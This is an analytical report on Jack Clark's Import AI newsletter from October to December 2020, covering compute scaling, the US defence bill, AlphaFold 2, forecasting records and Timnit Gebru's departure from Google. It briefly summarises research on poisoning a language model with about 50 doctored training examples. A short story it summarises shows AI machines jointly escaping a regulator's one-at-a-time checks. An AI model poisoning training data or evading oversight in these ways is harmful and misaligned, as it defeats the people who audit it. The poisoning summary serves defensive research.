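# Import AI, October to December 2020: AlphaFold 2, Timnit Gebru's exit from Google, and Jack Clark's last months at OpenAI

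## What was Import AI, and what did it argue in late 2020?

Import AI is a weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence research and policy. Jack Clark started it in 2016 and had reached issue 454 by April 2026. In the last three months of 2020 he was policy director of OpenAI, which had released the language model GPT-3 earlier that year. Before that he was a journalist, and on the newsletter's site he lists earlier jobs covering distributed systems for The Register, a technology news site, and neural networks for Bloomberg. He writes there that he aims to make a fast-moving technical field "legible" to many people, because he believes societies are more stable when knowledge of the technology spreads beyond specialists. In a blurb that Big Kid Lab copied onto its own site, Clark claimed more than ten thousand expert readers. That figure dates from after 2020, since the blurb also mentions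 Anthropic, the company he later co-founded.

Almost every issue mentions compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system, and large language models, neural networks that learn to predict words from a great deal of text. The examples in 2020 were Google's BERT, which Google's search engine already used, and GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

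Function approximation means training a system on examples until it reproduces the relation between inputs and outputs, without anyone having written down a rule. Clark gave an example in *Import AI 219*. Chemists looking for better catalysts for storing renewable energy can compute how molecules interact, but each simulation takes hours to weeks. Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University ran more than 250 million of the calculations and published the results so that others could train networks to estimate new ones with much less computation. Clark expected people to use networks "more and more" for science that takes too much computation to do directly. He grouped the catalyst project with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which led issue 226 seven weeks later.

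### The thirteen issues and their format

Clark published on Mondays, and the quarter's first issue was *Import AI 217* (Clark, 2020), on 5 October. Issue 221 is dated 2 November and issue 230 is dated 4 January 2021. They are nine issues and nine weeks apart, so he skipped no week, and the dates of the issues between them can be worked out. Most issue titles list three items, and this report gives only the opening words of each title.

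| Issue | Date (2020) | Title, opening words | Main item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 217 | 5 October | Deepfaked congressmen and deepfaked kids | A campaign advert with a synthetic Matt Gaetz |
| 218 | 12 October | Testing bias with CrowS | Sentence pairs that measure stereotypes in language models |
| 219 | 19 October | Climate change and function approximation | The catalyst dataset |
| 220 | 26 October | Google builds an AI borderwall | Google's work with the defence start-up Anduril |
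| 221 | 2 November | How to poison GPT3 | Hidden examples that corrupt a language model |
| 222 | 9 November | Making moonshots | What very large public projects need |
| 223 | 16 November | Why AI systems break | Google on models that fail outside the laboratory |
| 224 | 23 November | AI cracks the exaflop barrier | The new ranking of supercomputers |
| 225 | 30 November | Tencent climbs the compute curve | A system that plays Honor of Kings |
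| 226 | 7 December | AlphaFold | DeepMind's protein predictions |
| 227 | 14 December | MAAD-Face | A dataset of labelled faces |
| 228 | 21 December | Alibaba uses AI to spot knockoff brands | AI provisions in the US defence bill |
| 229 | 28 December | Apple builds a Hypersim dataset | Google's editing of its researchers' papers |

Each issue has four to eight research or news items. Each item has a headline, usually with a joke underneath, a summary under short labels such as "What they did", and links to the source. The summaries are mostly neutral, but many items close with a paragraph headed "Why this matters", where Clark gives an opinion or a prediction. For example, when Amazon gave Columbia University $1 million a year for five years to start an AI centre, Clark called such gifts a down payment on future graduates and a public relations exercise, then suggested that Amazon might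 be about to say more about its research.

Seven of the thirteen issues (218, 221, 222, 223, 225, 226 and 227) also have a section on AI policy by Matthew van der Merwe, which Clark edited lightly. Van der Merwe labelled his own opinions "Matthew's view", but people who cite the newsletter as "Clark" can easily misattribute them.

Every issue ends with a very short science fiction story by Clark, in a series named Tech Tales, and a list of the things that inspired it. In issue 218's story, set in 2032, a regulator checks a company's data centre for illegally intelligent machines. Each of the four machines stays within the limit on its own, but they sometimes exceed it when working together, which the regulator's software hadn't detected. Clark worked in AI policy, and the story is a fairly pointed illustration of a problem with testing systems one at a time, which his non-fiction items that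 autumn didn't discuss.

### One item in full: the Loon balloons

Loon was a project of Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide internet access to remote places from balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons had no engines to push them sideways, so they could steer only by rising or sinking until they met a wind blowing in a useful direction. They had to do this repeatedly to stay within range of a ground station. Google's researchers steered them with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the outcome, and gradually shifts to actions that score well.

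In *Import AI 226*, Clark first described the simulator used to train the controller, since letting a program learn by losing real balloons would be too expensive. Each trial covered two simulated days, with a command every three minutes, or 960 decisions. Winds are complicated and the simulator was slow, running about 40 steps a second, compared with more than 8,000 for a standard set of Atari games that researchers use for the same kind of training. The test on real balloons then covered 2,884 flight hours between 17 December 2019 and 25 January 2020. Balloons under the new controller spent 79% of their time in range, compared with 72% under the older one, and used about 29 watts to change altitude instead of 33.

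So coverage was seven percentage points higher, with about an eighth less power used. That's a solid engineering result from real flights. Clark noted that Google had said nothing about wider use, but he still expected some balloons to be "navigating our planet using their own little AI agents".

In January 2021, about six weeks later, Alphabet closed Loon. Loon's chief executive said the company had not found a way to lower costs enough for a lasting business. Clark's forecast had no date and covered only "some balloons", so the closure doesn't strictly refute it. But his reasoning looks weak, because he went from a successful trial to likely deployment without discussing whether the service could pay for itself, which better steering could not guarantee.

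### Scale

Import AI's most persistent argument that quarter was that more compute and data fairly reliably produce better systems, so the people who own the computers will learn the most.

Clark's main example was a system that the Chinese company Tencent built to play Honor of Kings, an online game in which two teams fight with characters of very different abilities. The number of possible line-ups is enormous, and a program that plays well with one may play badly with another. Clark (2020) wrote in *Import AI 225* that Tencent split the pool of 40 characters into groups and trained a separate model on each. Those models then acted as teachers for a single student model, which continued training on many more combinations. Tencent ran the resulting system in the public game for a week in May 2020, and it won 627,280 of 642,047 matches (97.7%) against top-ranked players.

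The training cluster had 250,000 processor cores and 2,000 graphics chips. Clark compared this with OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2, which had used up to about 150,000 processors and 3,000 graphics chips. He wrote that large computers are like telescopes, because a bigger one gives researchers an early look at things that will eventually run on ordinary equipment.

The image rests on an assumption that the cost of a given result keeps falling. Other items that autumn gave that assumption some support. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 220*, reported that Google had cut the error rate on a standard speech recognition test to 1.4% of words, from around 13.25% five years before. Google's model had a billion parameters and learnt first from about 30,000 hours of unlabelled audio, then from 960 hours with transcripts. Clark's verdict was roughly that pre-training might be dumb and undisciplined,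 but it works. In issue 218, he reported a similar pattern from the chip-maker NVIDIA, whose story-writing model rose from 74.5% to 93.0% on a measure of consistency as it grew from 124 million to 8.3 billion parameters.

Clark also expected AI and chip design to speed each other up. Google had cut the training time for one chip-design task from 8.6 hours to one, and better chips would in turn speed up training. "Things are going to accelerate rapidly from here," he wrote in October. In November he cited another Google result, a drop from 23 hours to about one in the time needed to train an image model, and argued that an organisation that trains faster trains more often, and so learns more than its rivals. But he conceded in the Tencent item that scale had made parts of research expensive, and in *Import AI 227* he regretted the sale of Element AI, a Canadian company founded as a counterweight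 to the American giants, because it left research in fewer hands.

There are two reasons to discount the argument a little. Clark worked at OpenAI, which had staked its future on scale, and compute is easy to measure badly. In issue 224 he reported that Japan's Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer, had passed two exaflops (two billion billion operations a second) on a test meant to resemble AI work. He explained that the test used mostly 16-bit numbers, which are quicker to handle than the 64-bit numbers of the main ranking, where Fugaku reached about half an exaflop. But he also expected supercomputer rankings to matter more and more for AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, later judged the main ranking a doubtful proxy for AI progress, because the machines on it mostly run numerical simulations and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. The clusters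 that mattered for AI were the ones companies built for themselves, like Tencent's.

In issue 225, Van der Merwe summarised a dissertation, *Are models getting harder to find?*, which compared progress on 93 benchmarks since 2012 with the number of scientists at work, adjusted for salaries. It found that research productivity had fallen by between 4% and 26% a year. This complicates Clark's picture but is compatible with it, because a field can speed up while each researcher adds less if it adds enough people and machines. The dissertation's measure of effort did not include machines.

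### Government

Clark wanted governments to have at least some access to the kind of computing power that private companies owned. In early November he reported that Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to protein research, had reached about one exaflop during the pandemic, with some 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million processor cores. Clark doubted that such a scattered network could train advanced AI, but he asked what would happen if governments paid for an exaflop of compute as a public resource.

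Clark cared just as much about measurement. He argued in issue 220 that governments must be able to measure AI before they can regulate it, and proposed that they build the means to do so themselves. He also had a personal stake as co-chair of the AI Index, a Stanford project that gathers such data. Still, the argument is hard to fault. He admitted in the same issue that any single benchmark turns out to be flawed once a system beats it, so he favoured ever-larger collections of tests.

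In December Congress took up several of these ideas at once. The National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that funds the US military, ran to 4,500 pages, and Clark, in *Import AI 228*, worked from a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. On the military side, the bill moved the Pentagon's main AI office up to report to the deputy secretary of defence and gave the secretary 180 days to assess whether the department could ensure that the AI it buys or builds is used ethically. The civilian part was broader:

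- a National AI Initiative, with an office in the White House and an advisory committee that would look at bias and policing, among other subjects;
- a task force to plan a national research cloud, meaning shared compute for academics;
- a wider role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including support for a framework for managing AI risks;
- research at the Department of Energy on large-scale AI training.

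Clark announced in his headline that the United States had "(finally)" passed "some meaningful AI regulations". "Regulations" is too strong. Nearly everything on his own list is an office, a study, a grant or a guideline, and none of it requires a private company to do anything before releasing a model. President Trump vetoed the bill two days after the issue came out, a possibility Clark had joked about, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. "Meaningful" has held up better, because companies and regulators have relied on the risk framework NIST published in January 2023.

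Clark blamed the Senate under Mitch McConnell for the amount of AI policy that was put into a military bill. The Senate had refused to pass most of the AI legislation before it, and Clark thought the United States was losing its lead as a result. That refusal is part of the explanation, but lawmakers of both parties also attach unrelated measures to the defence bill in most years because, as Clark pointed out, it is one of the few that always passes.

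Clark was warier of what governments might do with the technology. In *Import AI 221*, he described a method for counting people in crowds that adapts to a new camera without retraining, which makes surveillance much cheaper to set up (Clark, 2020). "Get ready to be counted hundreds of times a day," he wrote. In October he had predicted that by 2025 people would look back on the pandemic as a time when surveillance technology spread fast. The evidence he gave that week, which he called slight, was that one city in Indiana wanted face recognition for contact tracing.

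### Safety research

Clark's own items on safety were mostly about system failures, including those caused deliberately. In the best of them, he explained how to poison a language model. Researchers had shown that about 50 doctored training examples, none of which mentioned James Bond, could make a system misjudge the tone of sentences about James Bond between 25% and 50% of the time. If the examples included the name, the attack nearly always worked. No defence was foolproof, and the researchers concluded that developers need records of where their data comes from.

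Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, came up mainly in van der Merwe's section. He recommended Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* and shared an OpenAI job advert for work on aligning GPT-3. Clark's main contribution on the subject was an item in *Import AI 229* about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that had worked on the theory of safe advanced AI for longer than almost anyone. In 2018 MIRI had decided to keep its new results private by default. At the end of 2020 it announced limited progress on the research its leaders had been most excited about and said they were looking for more promising paths. MIRI expected to have spent about $7 million that year and to spend about the same in 2021.

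Clark gave MIRI credit for telling the world at all, on the grounds that "a signal is better than no signal". He also asked MIRI to publish the approaches if it now believed they would fail, so that others wouldn't repeat the work. That request matters more than the praise, because MIRI told outsiders that something had gone badly but not what it had tried or whether the idea or the execution was at fault. Other researchers can do very little with a negative result without those details.

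### Two forecasts, scored

Van der Merwe was enthusiastic about forecasting, and in issue 227 he quoted several estimates from Metaculus, a website where volunteers put probabilities on future events. Two of them can now be scored. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

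Metaculus users gave an 88% chance that someone would train a model with 100 trillion parameters, more than 570 times the size of GPT-3, before 2026. The question, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Barnett, 2020), resolved as Yes on 28 March 2022, almost four years early. The score is 0.014, which is excellent.

However, the question counted any deep learning model, including sparse ones, which use only a small part of their parameters for any given input and so can reach huge totals with a modest amount of computation. A reader with GPT-3 in mind would have pictured a dense model, which uses all its parameters every time. Metaculus later opened a question about dense models, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), and its users put the chance at 28% in mid-2025. No developer had announced such a model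 when the deadline passed. The forecasters were right about the question they were asked, but the 88% was misleading if read as a prediction about successors to GPT-3.

The other estimate was a 45% chance that GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion by 2025. It concerned a bet by the economist Robin Hanson, who would win if the total stayed below $1 billion. The Metaculus question, *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language*, counted only money from customers and set the deadline "before 2025". Hanson's side lost by a wide margin. According to *Will OpenAI reach $12B annualized revenue by end of 2025?*, a question on the rival prediction site Manifold, OpenAI's revenue was running at $1 billion a year in August 2023, $2 billion in February 2024 and $3.4 billion that June. Ten months at the February rate would come to about $1.7 billion. Some of OpenAI's income came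 from products other than GPT models, but not nearly enough for Hanson to win, and by the time the question closed Metaculus users gave him a 0.1% chance. The 2020 estimate scores 0.20, slightly better than a 50% forecast would have. Forecasters had thought Hanson slightly more likely to lose than to win, at a time when OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for only about six months.

Van der Merwe quoted these numbers to introduce a Metaculus tournament with $50,000 in prizes and questions on about 30 AI benchmarks, due to run until February 2023. He planned to enter and expected it to produce good judgements about near-term progress. Open Philanthropy, which had backed the tournament, examined Metaculus's record in what appears to be the same contest. It found that the site's forecasts had been slightly better than chance and worse than those on its other numerical questions, despite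 the prize money.

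## What did AlphaFold 2 achieve, and did Clark read it correctly?

Clark led *Import AI 226* with the biggest scientific result he covered that quarter. A week earlier, DeepMind, Alphabet's London AI company, had announced that its neural network AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. In a short item, Clark made a strong claim in the headline, added a caveat, and ended with a prediction about science in general. There are now several years of evidence on all three.

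### The problem and the blind test

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists call each link in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen, accepting a Nobel Prize, proposed that the sequence of amino acids should be enough to determine the shape. If so, a computer could in principle work out the shape from the sequence.

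Measuring a protein's shape in the laboratory takes months or years. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), reported 180 million known protein sequences but only about 170,000 measured structures. A computer can't try every possible shape, because a typical protein has 10^300 of them by one 1969 estimate.

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public, so teams cannot tune their methods to the answers. The teams receive the sequences and usually have three weeks to return their predictions (automatic servers get 72 hours), which independent assessors compare with the measured structures. The 2020 round, CASP14, drew 97 groups from 19 countries, according to the organisers' overview, *Critical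 Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). The organisers divided the proteins into 96 units for scoring. The hardest category, free modelling, is for units with no detectable resemblance to any known structure.

The first of two error measures that matter here is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD). To calculate it, the assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one, square the distance between each atom's predicted and measured positions, average the squares and take the square root. The result is in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Because the distances are squared, one badly placed loop can give an otherwise good prediction a high RMSD.

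The global distance test (GDT_TS) is more forgiving. It takes the percentages of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions and averages the four, a formula set out in *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Suppose a protein has ten residues, and a prediction puts 3 of them within 1 Å, 5 within 2 Å, 7 within 4 Å and 9 within 8 Å. The percentages are 30, 50, 70 and 90, which average to a score of 60. Moving the tenth residue from 10 Å out to 30 Å out doesn't change the score, but it does change the RMSD. If the other nine residues have errors of 0.5 Å (three of them), 1.5 Å (two), 3 Å (two) and 6 Å (two), the RMSD rises from 4.4 Å to 10 Å.

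Random predictions score around 20 on GDT_TS, and a score of about 50 means the overall fold is roughly right. These rules of thumb come from *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), a blog post by Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had built one of the first networks to predict structure directly from sequence. CASP's organisers informally treat 90 as competitive with experiment, because experimental measurements also contain errors.

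### What happened at CASP14

AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 in free modelling. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) gives the best median in free modelling as about 40 in 2016 and 58.9 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold competed. AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 on most targets until the late 2020s.

AlphaFold 2's margin over the other teams was just as unusual. CASP ranks teams by adding up z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction lies above the average entry. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported a total of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 90.8 for the runner-up, David Baker's group. Another team got a higher GDT_TS on only four targets. The assessors also found the targets harder than those of earlier rounds.

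Clark repeated DeepMind's statement that the average error was about 1.6 Å, "comparable to the width of an atom (or 0.1 of a nanometer)". The conversion is loose, since 1.6 Å is 0.16 of a nanometre. The average here is the median, so half of the predictions had larger errors. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's later paper in *Nature*, gives a smaller figure of 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. The figure is smaller largely because it leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each protein.

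Five predictions scored below 70. Three of those proteins were parts of larger complexes, where neighbouring chains help to determine the shape, and AlphaFold 2 modelled one chain at a time. Laboratories had determined the structures of the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance, and errors in those structures may partly explain the low scores. Kryshtafovych and colleagues noted that, for one of the two, the best predictions fitted the raw data better than the experimental structure did.

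Laboratories were using the predictions before the contest ended. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* (2020), a blog post by a doctoral student who attended, gives two examples. One group found a mistake in its own structure after comparing it with AlphaFold 2's prediction. Another had worked on a bacterial membrane protein for about two years and solved its structure within hours of receiving the prediction.

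### How AlphaFold 2 works

The system starts by searching databases for related sequences, mostly versions of the same protein in other organisms, and lines them up in a table. The table gives clues about the protein's shape, because two positions that tend to change together are probably close together in space, even if they are far apart on the chain. For example, if a positively charged residue sits next to a negatively charged one in the folded protein, a mutation that reverses one charge puts evolutionary pressure on the other to reverse as well. The system also takes in a few known structures of related proteins, if there are any.

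Earlier methods, including the first AlphaFold, reduced the table to statistics about pairs of residues, used a network to predict the distances between residues from those statistics, and then ran a separate program to find a shape that fitted the distances. AlphaFold 2 keeps the whole table and produces the final coordinates itself, so its developers could train every part together on the error in the finished structure.

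The main part of the network, which DeepMind named the Evoformer, has 48 blocks in a row. Each block updates the table of sequences and a second table with one entry for every pair of residues. It uses attention, a technique from language models in which the network learns how much each item should draw on every other item. Patterns in the sequences change the estimates about pairs, and those estimates change which parts of the sequences get more weight in the next update.

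The table of pairs also has to describe something that can exist in three dimensions. If residue A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. DeepMind built this constraint into the design by arranging updates in triangles, so the entries for two sides help correct the entry for the third.

A structure module then converts the tables into a shape. It treats each residue as a rigid piece that can move and rotate freely. All the pieces start at the same point with the same orientation, and the module shifts them step by step towards their final places. The chain can break along the way, which lets the module adjust every part at once. The module also predicts the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone.

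Finally, the system feeds its output back in and runs the whole network again, which DeepMind called recycling. With these repeats, a prediction passes through 192 blocks. To see what happened inside, Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to read out a shape after each block. The right shape appeared within the first few blocks for some proteins, but for ORF8, a small protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, the network kept rearranging the pieces almost to the end.

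The network also estimates its own error at each residue. Biologists can use these estimates to judge which parts of a prediction to trust, and DeepMind's staff relied on them during the contest to spot predictions that needed another look.

### Did DeepMind crack protein folding?

Clark wrote in his headline that DeepMind "cracks the protein folding problem". The organisers and DeepMind had used much the same language, but "the protein folding problem" covers several problems. AlQuraishi listed five: predicting the shape of one section of a protein, the shape of a whole protein, the shape of a complex of several proteins, the main shapes that a protein can switch between, and the process by which it folds. AlphaFold 2 did the first two very well for ordinary proteins, given a set of related sequences.

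AlphaFold 2 does not explain how proteins fold. A real protein folds in milliseconds to seconds without the information about evolutionarily related proteins that AlphaFold 2 uses. The system's intermediate shapes are steps in a computation and need not match the steps in a cell. Bouatta and colleagues compared it to a powerful new experimental technique, which finds the structure without explaining how the protein reached it. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group post said more bluntly that DeepMind had solved structure prediction, and that press reports were wrong to say it had solved folding.

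Kryshtafovych and colleagues defended the broader wording. They wrote that the worry about folding pathways grew out of a fallacious argument from the 1960s that a protein must follow a special route because it could never search all possible shapes. The fall in a protein's energy as it folds is enough to guide it. Biologists have also designed many new proteins that fold properly without designing any pathway for them. Accuracy on the hardest CASP14 targets did not drop when few evolutionarily related sequences were available.

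The reply about relatives is only partly convincing. On a much larger set of proteins, Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when the system had fewer than about 30 related sequences. And even if no special pathway is needed, a scientist who wants to know why some proteins misfold and cause disease still needs to understand how proteins fold. The organisers' more careful wording, that the problem is solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins", is more accurate. Clark's headline was wrong mainly in its choice of noun. His summary underneath was as careful as the organisers' wording, describing AlphaFold as a system for predicting structures without claiming that it explained folding.

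### How much did compute matter?

Clark ended the item with his largest claim, that AlphaFold pointed to a future in which people explore or even answer many fundamental questions by "dumping compute" into systems that learn to approximate natural processes. He had made the same function approximation argument about catalysts in October, and it fitted his general view of scale.

It's misleading as a description of AlphaFold 2. DeepMind trained the network for a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, which it said was roughly equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics chips. The company called this relatively modest by the standards of large AI models. The Tencent cluster that Clark had described a week earlier had ten to twenty times as many graphics chips, as well as ordinary processors. The comparison is rough, because the chips differ and a game-playing system needs many processors to run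 the game. Still, it suggests that a company like Tencent had enough compute for this breakthrough, and that compute alone doesn't explain it.

DeepMind still had far more computing power than academic groups. The Oxford post reported that the leading university groups had trained their models on about four graphics chips for a couple of weeks, and put the gap at roughly a hundredfold. By DeepMind's own conversion, it was more like 25 to 50 times. The author guessed that the total cost, including failed designs and test runs as well as the final training run, was several million dollars. The author also argued that DeepMind's real advantage was speed, since an experiment that took a university group a month might take DeepMind a few hours.

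The organisers doubted that this settled the matter. The other competitors combined probably had far more staff and computers than DeepMind, but these were spread over many small groups competing with each other. AlQuraishi also thought organisation mattered more than hardware. DeepMind had experienced people working full-time on one goal, and its conference abstract named 18 joint first authors, a way of sharing credit that university careers rarely reward.

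Some of the compute DeepMind used during CASP14 turned out to be unnecessary. It ran between 5 and 40 graphics chips for hours or days on each protein, and AlQuraishi couldn't see why the design would need so much. DeepMind later found that it could drop a step that ran the network repeatedly on different samples of the related sequences, with little or no loss of accuracy. Without that step, and with faster code, a protein of 384 residues took about a minute on a single chip.

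Clark mentioned "a clever enough architecture" alongside compute, but he left out data. The 170,000 structures used in training came from decades of laboratory work, mostly in universities and with public money, and the Oxford post estimated that taxpayers had spent several orders of magnitude more on this work than DeepMind had to spend. The sequences also mattered. When Jumper and colleagues reran the CASP14 proteins without two large databases, both rich in sequences gathered from soil, seawater and similar sources, the mean score dropped by 6.1 points. Removing only one of them lowered it by less than a point.

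The best evidence on the role of data comes from RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA that also folds into complicated shapes. By 2024 many groups had applied the same kinds of networks to RNA, but in that year's contest, CASP16, almost all predictions for RNA without a known relative were poor, and the best deep learning methods did no better than traditional ones. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) thought the most likely reason was that far fewer structures are known for RNA than for proteins, though RNA may also be harder in itself. So Clark's prediction needs qualifying. Learned approximations work where someone has already collected enough good examples, which can take far longer than training the network.

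### What the "v1" system could not do

Clark also wrote that AlphaFold was "very much a 'v1' system", though it was DeepMind's second and a completely new design. He expected later versions to model how proteins move and to predict structures in finer detail. He quoted the structural biologist Peijun Zhang, who doubted that AI would soon work out how the many parts of a large molecular machine fit together.

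Other researchers first needed access to the system. AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's talk at CASP14 "barely resembled a methods talk", which Clark's item didn't mention. DeepMind published the full method in July 2021 and released its code. It also opened a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. *Where to From Here?* put the database at nearly 250,000 predicted structures. A year later DeepMind expanded it to nearly all catalogued proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, and Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

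Clark was right about motion, and he still is. DeepMind had already run into the problem during CASP14. One target was a transporter, a protein that moves substances across a cell membrane by switching between an inward-facing and an outward-facing shape. AlphaFold 2's first five predictions were nearly identical, so the team had to remove the related sequences, steer the network with known structures in the other state, and then put back about 30 sequences. The problem is partly due to the training data, which come mostly from crystals, where a protein is held in one position. At CASP16 the assessors counted partial successes on five of ten targets with several distinct shapes, but only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was reasonably accurate. Kryshtafovych and colleagues described the state of the art as "still very poor".

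Finer detail has mattered less than Clark expected, at least for single proteins. AlphaFold 2 already placed most side chains well. Scores have barely risen since 2022 because predictions for most proteins are now about as close to the measurements as experimental error allows. DeepMind introduced AlphaFold 3 in 2024 to handle proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, but it improved the CASP16 results only modestly overall.

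Zhang's doubt about complexes has proved less accurate for groups of a few proteins. After teams adapted AlphaFold's methods to complexes, accuracy at the places where proteins touch rose sharply in the 2022 contest, and by 2024 the median score was about 0.8 out of 1. AlQuraishi had predicted something like this when he called complexes an engineering problem. Antibodies attached to their targets remain difficult to predict because the two have not evolved together, so related sequences hold few clues. Even the best group at CASP16 did poorly on three of eight such complexes.

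Clark quoted Andrei Lupas, a biologist who had helped to judge CASP14, as saying that AlphaFold would change medicine. AlQuraishi's answer for drug discovery in the short term was "most likely no", because most of the cost comes later, in finding out what a drug does in the body. Predictions of how a drug-like molecule sits in a protein have since improved a lot. At CASP16, AlphaFold 3's median error on this task was just over 1 Å, so about half of its predictions met the standard the organisers thought a working chemist would want. But these were fairly easy cases, involving well-known drug targets with similar complexes already on record.

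Chemists also need to know how tightly a molecule binds, which the CASP16 teams predicted badly. The best agreement between predicted and measured rankings was 0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. The organisers then gave the teams the measured structures of the complexes for a second attempt. The predictions did not improve, which suggests that better structures alone won't solve the problem of predicting binding strength in drug design.

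## Why did Gebru leave Google, and how did Import AI report it?

The issue that led with AlphaFold also reported that Timnit Gebru had left Google, where she had run the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell since 2018. Gebru was known for a study showing that commercial systems for guessing a person's gender from a photograph worked almost perfectly on white men and badly on Black women. She left on 2 December 2020, five days before the issue came out, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models.

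### From the paper to the exit

Simonite (2021) traced the paper to September 2020 in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. Gebru and Mitchell had learnt that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of language models without anyone from their team. Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they agreed to write something together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other colleagues. In October Gebru mentioned the draft to Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, who replied that it wasn't his area but he would learn from reading it.

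Google reviews its researchers' papers before publication. According to Vice, Gebru submitted this one for review on 7 October and received approval the next day. The authors sent it to a conference on fairness and technology scheduled for the following March.

On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice president two levels above Gebru, called a video meeting at about two and a half hours' notice. She told Gebru to withdraw the paper, or take the Google authors' names off it, by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. On Thanksgiving, Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of criticisms from a document he had orders not to send her. According to Gebru's notes, the unnamed critics found the paper too bleak, complained that it handled topics "casually", and proposed no specific edits. They also claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper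 raised.

Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply the next day and asked for a conversation. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), she said that Kacholia replied on Monday 30 November by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for later papers. Otherwise she would leave, after some time to prepare her team. The second went to an internal mailing list for women in Google's main AI lab and their allies. In it, she described what had happened to her paper and told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because leaders faced "zero accountability". Platformer published the full text in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher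 fired at Google*.

Kacholia replied the following night that Google could not agree to the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru, who was on holiday, first heard the news from one of her staff, who asked whether she had resigned.

On 3 December Google employees published an open letter condemning "unprecedented research censorship", NPR (2020) reported. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed it. In a memo to all staff on 9 December, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised that Gebru's departure had led some of them to question their place at the company, and he promised to look into it. Gebru replied that the memo had "no plans for accountability", according to Axios' *Google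 CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020). A week later her former team wrote to Pichai. Fortune (2020) reported that they wanted apologies from Dean and Kacholia, and an offer for Gebru to return at a higher level.

### Fired or resigned?

Dean told staff on 3 December that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her conditions, and that Google accepted "her decision to resign". Gebru says she offered to negotiate a leaving date and that Google fired her. CBS News' *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar* pointed out that Pichai's memo avoided the words "resign" and "fired".

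The two sides mostly agree on the facts. Gebru did say she would leave if her conditions weren't met, but she hadn't set a date, and Google made her departure immediate. Kacholia gave a second reason, the message to the mailing list, which would be irrelevant if Google were only accepting a resignation. Bengio knew of no resignation. Vice added that under California law, an employer who sends someone away before their announced leaving date has fired them. "Fired" is more accurate than "resigned", though it leaves out the ultimatum.

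It is less clear why Google acted so fast, and Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper. One employee who knew the review process told him that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Search, where Google already used BERT, had brought in $26.3 billion in the latest quarter. Others suspected a turf war with teams that worked on similar questions but had closer ties to Google's products. Gebru had also clashed with managers for two years over how Google treated women and Black employees, and one researcher there described her behaviour as "very far outside the norm". Gebru herself didn't think the outcome was only about the paper. That seems right, since researchers at Google could usually work through a manager's objections, and she had very little chance to do so.

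### Dean's objections to the paper

Dean gave staff two reasons for rejecting the paper. The authors had shared it only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks' notice, and it "ignored too much relevant research".

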